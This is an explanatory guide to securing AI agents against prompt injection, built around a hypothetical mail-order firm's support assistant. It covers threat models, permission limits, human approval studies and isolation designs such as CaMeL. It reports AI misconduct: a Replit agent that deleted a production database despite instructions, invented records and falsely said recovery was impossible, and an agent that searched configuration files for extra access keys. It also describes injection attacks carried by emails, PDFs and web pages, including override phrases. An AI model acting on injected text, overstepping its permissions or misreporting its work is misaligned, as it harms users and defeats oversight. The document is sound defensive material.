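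Meta works through an email assistant that has all three properties and shows that removing any one of them breaks the attack. For the mail-order firm, the options would be these:

- The assistant reads messages only from trusted senders. This is useless for a support desk that has to answer strangers.
- It loses access to customer records and the payment system, and answers only general questions about deliveries and returns.
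- It reads messages and records, but an employee approves each refund and each email before it goes out.

An agent's configuration can also change partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

### What the two tests miss

Willison's test covers only data theft, so it does not cover false refunds or deleted files. Meta's rule covers both when an outsider's text causes them, but its accompanying diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), is too generous in labelling every pair of properties "Safe". An attacker could still get an assistant with no access to customer data to send a scam from the firm's real address to a list of people the attacker supplies.

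An agent that reads only trusted text can also do serious damage. In 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the old ones. Help Net Security, which describes the case, notes that there was no attacker. Under Meta's rule, an agent that can access and change a sensitive system would need no supervision if it read only trusted text.

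Meta describes the rule more carefully in its text than in its diagram. It warns that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, so it can miss text planted in an agent's memory that takes effect in a later session, when the agent has a different pair of properties.

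These tests are best for sorting agents by priority. An agent with all three properties goes to the top of the list, but one with two still needs a closer look.

### Using the OWASP and Five Eyes lists

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. Its entries include agent behaviour hijacking, tool misuse and exploitation, and identity and privilege abuse. The firm can use the list by taking one tool from the inventory and writing down, for each entry, either a specific way it could happen or the reason it cannot. "A customer's email makes the assistant refund an order that nobody returned" is more useful than "Tool misuse: medium risk" because it identifies a tool, a source of text and a loss, which gives the firm something specific to fix.

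According to Help Net Security, OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. The same hostile email will therefore appear under several headings, and the firm should treat it as one problem with several effects. The firm can use the other four categories to look for failures that do not begin with an injection. OpenAI's guide has a similar table that pairs each failure with something to check. For runaway execution, where an agent keeps repeating an action, the check is whether anything outside the model enforces a limit.

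Chu points out that lists sorted by type of attack do not show which part of a system is vulnerable or how long an attack may take to have an effect. A team that imagines each attack as a single event can easily miss a planted memory that changes an agent's behaviour weeks later. For each entry, the firm can ask what happens if the harmful text stays in the system.

The Five Eyes agencies sort risks into five categories by where they arise, which partly makes up for this. They illustrate each category with an invented scenario, and the one for design risks is about a support agent much like the mail-order firm's.

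| Category | The agencies' scenario | What the mail-order firm should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to it and uses that access to approve payments. | What can the assistant's accounts do that its job does not require? |
| Design and configuration | A support-ticket agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who controls an add-on reaches account functions, then the agents for billing and refunds. | Does the software check permission for every request, and can one agent reach another? |
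| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. It deletes them, because its permissions allow it to. | What could the assistant do that fits its instructions but defeats their purpose? |
| Structural | Linked agents pass unclear tasks to each other, accept false results and select a malicious tool. | If one part fails or returns false information, what else relies on it? |
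| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show which one caused it. | Could the firm trace a refund to the message and the rule that allowed it? |

The two lists overlap substantially, so a small firm does not need a separate assessment for each. It could work through OWASP's entries and then use the five categories to look for gaps, particularly in accountability, which a team thinking only about attackers may forget.

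### How likely an attack is

Researchers have shown many times that these attacks work. In June 2025, Willison listed 17 products in which someone had found this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot. That August, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day, each on a vulnerable tool. By the middle of the month, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025), he had covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others. These demonstrations show that the flaw is widespread, but not how often criminals use it.

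In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for real prompt injection attempts on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for typical phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They used Gemini to classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks, text meant to make assistants recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

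The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be a small number of pages. The search would also have missed unusual wording, most social media and all private email, which is the route that matters to the mail-order firm.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found pages with a clearer criminal purpose. One contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for any agent that could make payments. Another tried to steer agents towards a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

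By summer 2026, criminals were selling each other programs that put hidden instructions for AI agents into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for them on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One PDF looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained instructions for any agent that scanned it to send all spreadsheet files to the attacker. The antivirus scanners that checked it found nothing wrong. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would obey the instructions, because of where they were placed in the file. It also wrote that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research, and suggested this was because criminals have little need to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint's caution is more convincing because it sells email security and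 so has a reason to exaggerate the threat. Barracuda has since found emails containing hidden instructions in real phishing campaigns.

None of these studies confirms that an injected instruction caused an organisation to lose money or data. The Replit deletion did real damage, but it resulted from an agent's own error. Attackers have also put malicious code into software packages that agents depend on, but that is more a supplier problem than one of hostile messages. The shortage of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because victims may never notice an attack like EchoLeak.

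The mail-order firm can work out how small chances add up, even though it cannot calculate a probability from this evidence. Suppose it receives one hostile email a day and each has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. With a 0.1% chance per email, it is still about 31%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would have a higher chance of success than in either case. Because the firm cannot know the true rate, it should rank possible outcomes mainly by the damage they would do.

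### Ranking the support assistant's worst outcomes

OpenAI's guide defines three terms that are useful for deciding what could go wrong with an agent. Its "reachable surface" is everything it can access, do or contact. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm that is still possible with controls in place. Its "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a separate decision.

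The support assistant can reach all 200,000 customer records. Suppose one search returns up to 500 records and the assistant may search five times for each message. An attacker could then extract 2,500 records with one email, and all of them with 80 emails if the results did not overlap. If the firm could verify the sender's identity and the database returned only that sender's orders, the same email would expose nobody else's data, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

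| Rank | Outcome | How far it could go before anyone intervenes | Whether the firm could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant emails customer records to an attacker | 2,500 records per message under the limits above | No |
| 2 | It sends customers a scam from the firm's genuine address | Every address it can find, up to any limit on sending | No, though the firm could warn customers |
| 3 | It issues false refunds | The payment system's limit, if there is one | Partly, if someone notices before the money has gone |
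| 4 | It makes its own mistakes, such as paying a refund twice | Usually one customer at a time | Usually |

The leak ranks above the scam because it is complete as soon as the email is sent, while the scam works only if customers believe it. False refunds rank third because the firm can see them in its accounts and bears the loss itself. They may well be the most likely of the deliberate attacks, since they pay the attacker directly and Forcepoint's examples targeted payments. If the payment system had no limit, refunds could cost the firm more in one night than it could afford, and they would rank first.

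OpenAI also points out that approving an email before it goes out does not undo the earlier sensitive search, and the data may leave by another permitted route. The firm should therefore treat access to the records as a risk in itself, even if an employee checks every reply.

### Deploying, restricting or refusing

Read literally, the Five Eyes guidance rules out the mail-order assistant. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They also suggest considering other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. They reason that security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, so organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

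OpenAI argues that a company should start with a narrow purpose and allow more as it gathers evidence that the limits work. It warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI earns money when companies use more agents, and its guide contains no measurements showing that this gradual expansion is safe. But its warning about workarounds is plausible, and the marketing employee's browser extension is an example of one. Traficom takes a position between the two. It says the right level of autonomy depends on how difficult the task is and how much damage an error could do, and that an organisation has to judge each case separately.

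Much of the disagreement is about whether "low-risk" describes a task alone or a task together with its controls. Answering customers' questions about their orders is much more sensitive if the assistant can search every record than if the database returns only the sender's. The agencies do not settle this, but they recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually increasing their access, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. That approval would be unnecessary if they expected agents never to be involved in such actions. They offer no figures on incidents either, and their scenarios are invented. Without good data on either side, it makes sense to follow the agencies' strict advice where harm would be irreversible, and to expand gradually where the firm can cap a loss and recover from it.

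On that basis, the mail-order firm could deploy an assistant that answers general questions and has no access to customer records. If the assistant also handles orders, the firm could let it look up only the verified sender's orders and have an employee approve refunds. If a tenth of the 1,000 daily messages asked for a refund, there would be 100 approvals a day. The firm should not let the assistant search all customers' records or email anyone except the person who wrote in. An ordinary tracking page would answer many questions about late parcels without a language model.

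The firm needs to make a separate decision about the office software's summary feature, because it cannot redesign the feature. It can reduce what each employee can open, and switch the feature off for those who pay suppliers, since one of the emails Barracuda found was designed to change a supplier's payment details. The firm should remove the browser extension, but someone will probably install another one unless the marketing team gets an approved tool for writing product descriptions.

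## Limiting permissions and requiring human approval

The mail-order firm has decided that its support assistant may look up only the orders of the customer who wrote in. The firm has to enforce this rule in ordinary software between the model and the firm's other systems, because a hostile email could make the model ignore a written instruction. That software should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its current task needs. Employees can then decide cases that no fixed rule can settle, although people in published studies often approved harmful requests.

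### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. If an agent used an employee's login instead, the firm's logs would record the agent's actions under the employee's name, and the firm couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the employee too. Sharing an employee's login, or a key that other programs already use, is still the quickest way to connect an agent.

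The agencies also warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share. They recommend that credentials expire when a job is complete, and that agents receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. The support assistant holds a permanent database account, a payment key and a mailbox login. The firm could replace the database account with a token that its software issues for each message. Each token would last five minutes and give access to one customer's orders. A thief who copied the token would have little time to use it. A hijacked assistant could still use the token during those five minutes, so the damage would depend on what the token permits.

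Agents sometimes look for extra credentials without an attacker prompting them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, describes an agent that met a login error and searched configuration files for other access keys instead of asking the user. Any key an agent can reach is in effect a permission, even if nobody meant to grant it. The firm's software should therefore add credentials to a tool call after the model has written it, so that the model never sees them.

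### Access no wider than the requesting user's

In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, the company gives its purchasing agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. When an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays discovery. If the agent could draft orders but not approve payments, the same attack would produce false drafts rather than approved payments.

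An agent should also have no more access than the person it is working for. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user it is helping. This limit is necessary for an assistant used by employees, but it may not be enough. The EchoLeak attack used only the employee's access, but the instructions came from an outsider who had no right to any of the data.

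The NCSC post's rule for this case is that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. David C took the rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the model reads text from several parties, it should be able to do only what every one of them is allowed to do. In set notation, the permitted actions are *A* ∩ *P₁* ∩ … ∩ *Pₙ*, where *A* is the assistant's own permissions and *P₁* to *Pₙ* are those of everyone whose text is in the prompt. The lower privileges must last as long as the text stays in the prompt, so the firm should start a new session for each customer.

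A supplier's message would therefore give the assistant no access to customer records. Forwarded messages are harder to handle because the firm's software can't reliably tell who wrote each paragraph. If a customer pastes in a stranger's email, the rule, read strictly, would let the assistant give only public information, such as delivery times. The firm would probably treat the whole message as the customer's instead, and accept the risk that a stranger who persuades a customer to forward something might reach that one customer's record. Information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from, can apply the rule more precisely when the sources are known.

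The rule only works if the firm knows who is writing, but an email's sender address can be forged. Customers who want help with an order could sign in through a link, and the firm's software would then attach their customer number to the session.

Refunds need their own rule. The firm could set its payment system to issue them automatically only when the warehouse has recorded the returned goods, and only to the card that paid for the order. The assistant would pass on the request, and a persuasive email would not change the warehouse's record.

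### Checking permission at every tool call

In the Five Eyes support-ticket scenario, the software checks permission only at start-up, and nobody has properly reviewed the privileges of a third-party scheduling component. Once an attacker takes over that component, the agent still relies on its original permission, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker can then reach the billing and refund agents because the organisation has not properly separated them.

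To prevent this, the firm's software should check every tool call against current rules. *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), calls the program that does this a policy enforcer. The model proposes an action, and the enforcer approves it or sends back a refusal. One example rule in the paper allows a money transfer only if the recipient is a verified contact. For the support assistant, the enforcer would check each time that the session is still valid, that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, and that the refund is within its limits. The agent must not be able to change these rules or widen its own permissions.

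A policy enforcer can use ordinary code or another model to make its decisions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) review 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They point out that models used for enforcement are unpredictable and still vulnerable to prompt injection. Xiang and colleagues accept that fixed rules cannot cover every task for an open-ended agent, and would let a model make some narrow decisions without reading untrusted text directly. The mail-order firm does not need a model to check refunds, because ordinary code can compare the amount with €50.

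Even ordinary code may check the wrong thing, as happened in the AI code editor Cursor. Its agent could automatically run commands on an allowlist, a list of approved commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708*, the official record published in January 2026, versions before 2.3 also ran some commands that were not on the list, without asking the user. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these commands and alter environment variables, which are settings that other programs read. This could change what a trusted command did. In Help Net Security's example, "git branch", a routine command for managing versions of code, could run whatever the attacker wanted. The allowlist made the attack easier because it let the agent run the trusted command without the user's approval.

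The mail-order firm could make a similar mistake. Its allowlist might permit the assistant to email a customer only at the address on file. But if the assistant can also change that address, an attacker can use the approved tool to send the customer's details elsewhere. The firm therefore has to restrict both the approved action and anything that changes what it does.

### Spending and rate limits

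The firm needs to limit both the size of each refund and the daily total. If it only limited each refund to €50, an attacker who got round the warehouse check could collect €50,000 in a night through 1,000 refunds. A €500 daily limit alone would let the attacker take the full amount in one payment that nobody reviewed. With both limits, the attacker could collect at most ten €50 refunds a day.

The payment system should keep the running total because it sees every refund. If each assistant session kept its own count, an attacker could get another €500 by starting a new session. Once the total reaches €500, further requests should go to an employee, so honest customers still get their money.

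A daily limit gives the firm time to notice an attack but doesn't stop it. An attacker who took €500 every day for a month would collect €15,000. The firm should investigate whenever the assistant reaches the limit. It should also cap searches and emails per session, and the time a task may run. The Five Eyes agencies recommend such caps to interrupt malicious activity.

### Isolated execution and outgoing traffic

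A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections that someone has allowed. Sandboxes matter most for agents that write and run code. The support assistant doesn't run code, but it opens customers' attachments. The firm could convert these to plain text in a sandbox with no internet access, so that a malicious file could not reach the customer database. The Five Eyes agencies also advise organisations to isolate high-risk agents from each other and to prevent agents from writing to logs, so that an attacker cannot use an agent to erase evidence.

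Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also cannot block false refunds without blocking real ones, because the assistant needs access to the payment system for both.

A flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, shows how the boundary itself can fail. The agent was supposed to change files only in the folder where the user had started it. But in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, the software could set the boundary using a folder path written by the model, according to *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. The agent could then write files and run commands outside the user's folder, wherever the Codex program had permission. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0 by basing the boundary on where the user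 had started the session.

The same error would undo the mail-order firm's most important limit. If the database took the customer number from the model's tool call, a hijacked assistant could retrieve any customer's orders by supplying a different number, so the number has to come from the signed-in session.

The Codex flaw did not affect the agent's separate block on network access. An attacker could have damaged files but would have had more trouble sending them out, so it makes sense to restrict outgoing traffic even when a sandbox seems secure. The mail-order firm could let the assistant's server connect only to the order database, the payment system, the mail server and the company that supplies the model. Every entry on such a list needs checking, because EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service that was on the approved list. Data could still leave by email, so the mail software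 should fill in the signed-in customer's address itself and remove outside links and images from the reply.

### The support assistant before and after

If nobody has limited searches or refunds, one hijack of the assistant can reach all 200,000 customer records and pay out unlimited refunds. A cap on searches alone would only make the attacker send more emails. With the new controls, one hijack reaches much less:

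| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | All 200,000 | The signed-in sender's own record |
| Refunds | No limit | At most €50 each and €500 a day in total |
| Email | Any address | The signed-in sender's address on file |
| Database access | Permanent account | Five-minute token for one customer |
| Outgoing connections | Any site | Four named systems |

The model is as easy to fool as before. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can still read that customer's record, and a dishonest customer who sends back an empty box may get €50. The limits also prevent the assistant from helping someone who has lost access to their account or who is asking about a present that another person ordered, so employees will have to answer these messages.

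### Which actions need a person's approval

The firm should require approval for actions that are irreversible or costly, or that affect people outside the firm. The Five Eyes agencies list deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network as examples, and advise organisations to classify actions by impact, reversibility and likelihood of harm. They also say that the people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval. An agent should not decide this, because an attacker who can persuade it to issue a refund can probably also persuade it that the refund needs no review.

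For the support assistant, an employee would approve refunds above €50, changes to the email address on a customer's account, and any message to several customers at once. The assistant could look up the sender's orders and reply to the sender without approval. Requests to delete logs should need approval from someone outside the support team.

Some cases need a person even when little money is at stake. Xiang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is a more fundamental reason for human involvement than risk, because even a perfect model cannot determine what someone meant or would accept. For example, a customer might write that a €30 lamp arrived broken and that they threw it away. The warehouse has no return to record, and no fixed rule can establish whether the story is true.

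*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care whether they can undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what happened, as well as whether the agent has permission. How closely they monitor an agent also depends on how tired they are and how much time they have.

A firm that buys a finished agent may have less choice. Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and automated review that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off.

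### What the approver has to see

An approval request that shows only the next action can hide the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

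They tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
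| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. Compared with the full log, the adjusted estimate ranged from almost 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they also refused slightly more of the legitimate ones.

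Hossain and colleagues base their design on four principles: the approval screen should repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action that will run, state its combined effect, and link each claim to evidence the reviewer can open. If the details change after approval, the software should check again.

At the mail-order firm, a request that reads only "Approve refund for Ms Novak?" would leave the employee to search three other systems before judging the refund. A better request would show that the assistant is proposing to pay €180 to the card used for a particular order, that the warehouse has no record of a return, and that this would be the customer's third refund this month. It would also include the firm's refund rule and the customer's own message.

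*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

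### How approval becomes a habit

Anthropic reported in its earlier post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about each step.

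Anthropic also arranged a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results call for some caution because Anthropic used them to justify making its own automated reviewer the default, and because the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to protect. Still, the setting alone can't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session. The reviewer looked less reliable in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still recommends that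 people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. A second group, who used an automated reviewer that referred doubtful actions to them, blocked 53.9%. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions.

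The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, so they had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The study does not show why they approved so many, and some participants were not recruited at random. But the result suggests that a firm should not treat "ask a person" as the safe choice whenever it cannot decide on a rule. The mail-order firm should prohibit what it never wants, such as sending one customer's details to another, and reserve approval for requests that an employee could reasonably accept or refuse.

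Approval also depends on the kind of request. Among Yan's participants who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, about a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People may be especially likely to approve actions that look helpful, and a hostile email can easily make a refund look like good customer service.

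### When the agent misleads the approver

Even an attentive employee can make the wrong decision if the agent supplies the facts. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on realistic tasks with agents that attackers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, although three-quarters had said they were confident they could recognise AI risks. People with technical expertise did worse in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

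Some security warnings increased people's trust in the agent because they made the system seem open about its risks. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings should interrupt the task and be easy to check. For example, a message could stop a refund because the warehouse has no record of the goods, and link to the warehouse's records. A permanent notice saying "AI can make mistakes" doesn't interrupt the task or give people anything specific to check.

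The firm should not let the assistant write the justification for a refund it proposes. Anthropic similarly hides Claude's explanations from its automated reviewer so that Claude cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The employee's screen should take the amount, recipient and order history directly from the firm's systems. The customer's message may still be misleading, but the employee will know that it is the customer's account. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement of an action's consequences could also mislead a reviewer, so the software should show when evidence is missing.

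### What approval costs

Suppose the firm receives 100 refund requests a day. It turns down 40 because the customer has not returned the goods or has no right to a refund. Another 20 are for small refunds averaging €20, so the payment system pays out €400 automatically and stays below its daily limit. The remaining 40 are above the €50 limit and go to an employee, who spends two minutes on each, or 80 minutes a day.

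Two minutes per refund is much longer than the 16 to 39 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured, but their volunteers did not have to open order records or contact anyone. If an employee got through all 40 refunds in 11 minutes, at about 16 seconds each, the firm should suspect that nobody was checking them. Splitting the work into two sittings would be sensible, because attention fell sharply after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test. If nobody is available to check the refunds, they should wait.

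Approving every reply would take far more staff time. At two minutes per reply, 1,000 messages a day would take about 33 hours, more than four employees' full working days. The firm can avoid this because the assistant now sends each reply only to the signed-in customer and can include only that customer's data.

The 80 minutes provide a useful but unreliable check. If an employee approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, the rate for the best screen in Hossain's study, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.758⁵). The firm should therefore set an amount above which a second person must separately check any approved refund. It could also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a fake refund request to the queue, much as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands. If employees keep approving the fake requests, the firm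 should stop accepting large refund requests through the assistant.

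## Designs that keep untrusted text from directing actions

Permission limits and approvals reduce the harm a hijacked assistant can do, but they do not stop an email from hijacking it. In a typical assistant, the model that reads the email also chooses the next tool call. Researchers have designed systems that separate these jobs. The model that reads untrusted text has no tools, and ordinary code decides which actions that text may influence. These designs blocked nearly all the attacks in most published tests, but they prevented assistants from completing some legitimate tasks.

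### Enforcing security outside the model

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. The principle also covers the agent's output, which can leak data through a link or carry instructions to another agent. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current models, so they propose agents that can do less but stay secure even when an attacker fools the model.

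*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "reference monitor" of 1972, a forerunner of the policy enforcer. A reference monitor must check every request for access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Another precursor is Biba's integrity model of 1977, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data may no longer make changes that require more trust. The NCSC's rule on lowering a model's privileges applies the same principle.

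### Patterns for narrow tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, the strictest of which is the action-selector. The model translates a request into an item on a fixed list, such as "send a link to the customer's last order", and the result is never passed back to the model. A hostile message can make the model pick the wrong item but cannot add one to the list. The mail-order firm could answer most questions about late parcels this way, but the assistant could not help with requests its developers had not anticipated.

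Plan-then-execute lets an agent use several tools in a row. The agent writes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, then keeps to the list. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change what the email says. The pattern is also weak if the planned tools are powerful. An assistant that plans to search for and move files could still be tricked into moving confidential files to a public drive.

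Map-reduce suits large collections of documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns an answer that code can check, such as yes or no. The software then combines the answers. If the firm used this pattern to find invoices among its suppliers' emails, a hostile email could be mistaken for an invoice but could not affect how the assistant treated the others.

Context minimisation helps when the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message from the prompt, so the model writes its answer using the current offers and without the instruction about the discount.

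### Two models, one of them without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-model pattern for tasks that require an agent to read free text and then act on what it finds. A privileged model receives the trusted request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

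For example, a task might require an address from a stranger's email. The privileged model prompts the quarantined model to find the address, and the orchestrator stores the result under a name such as ADDRESS_1. The privileged model can then write a tool call that sends a file to ADDRESS_1 without seeing the address. The orchestrator fills in the real value only when the call runs. If the stored value contains a hostile instruction, the email program receives it as a badly formed address, and it never reaches the privileged model.

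An attacker can still fool the quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant that uses the quarantined model to draft replies. A hostile email could make that model hide confidential details in the draft as invisible characters, or add instructions aimed at whoever receives the reply. The privileged model would then send the draft without reading it.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task instead of choosing one tool call at a time. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example.

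### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL has four parts, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe in detail:

1. A planning model reads the trusted request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in the language Python. It sees no untrusted data.
2. A quarantined model without tools extracts facts from untrusted text, or summarises it, when the program asks.
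3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy written in ordinary code.

The labels are a form of information-flow control. If the program combines values *x* and *y* into a value *z*, then *z* has all the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both may read it. In set notation, *S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)* for the sources and *R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)* for the readers. A policy might allow an email only if the recipient is in *R(z)*, or a payment only if *S(z)* contains only the firm's own records.

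This protection depends on the request being trustworthy. An office assistant usually takes its request from an employee, but the mail-order firm's requests come from customers, any of whom may be hostile. If the firm's software passed a customer's email to the planning model as the request, an attacker's instructions could become part of the program. The firm therefore has to write the request itself and treat the whole email as untrusted data.

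### A refund email in CaMeL

Suppose a signed-in customer writes that she has returned a broken €30 lamp and wants her money back. Further down, the email tells the assistant to pay €50 to a different card and to include the names and addresses from the latest large orders in its reply. The firm's standing request is to read the message, find the order, issue any refund that is due and reply. The planning model might turn this into the following program:

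```
message = read_message()
claim = quarantined_model("Find the order number and reason", message)
order = find_order(claim.order_number, signed_in_customer)
if warehouse_has_received(order):
    issue_refund(order.price_paid, order.payment_card)
else:
    ask_employee(order, claim.reason)
reply = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", message, order)
send_email(signed_in_customer.address, reply)
```

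The quarantined model reads the whole email, including the hostile instructions. Those instructions may affect its output, but it can return only an order number and a reason. The interpreter labels both as coming from the customer. The policy accepts an order number from a customer because the database searches only that customer's orders.

Before the refund, the interpreter checks that the amount and the card come from the order record. They do, so €30 goes back to the card that paid for the lamp. If the planning model had taken the amount from the email, the amount's label would have shown its source and the interpreter would have blocked the refund.

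The demand for other customers' addresses fails because no step in the program looks them up, and the email cannot add such a step. When the program reaches the reply, the interpreter checks the sources of its text. The text draws on the customer's message and her order, and she may read both, so the interpreter allows the reply to go to her address. It would block the same text from being sent to a stranger.

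The firm's standing request never changes, so its developers could simplify this design by writing the program once, testing it and using it for every message. They would still need the quarantined model and the checks, but not a planning model that might write a slightly different program each time.

### What gets past the checks

CaMeL's labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the customer claims that the lamp arrived broken and she threw it away, the reason field holds the kind of information it is meant to hold. The program passes the claim to an employee, who may believe it even if it is false.

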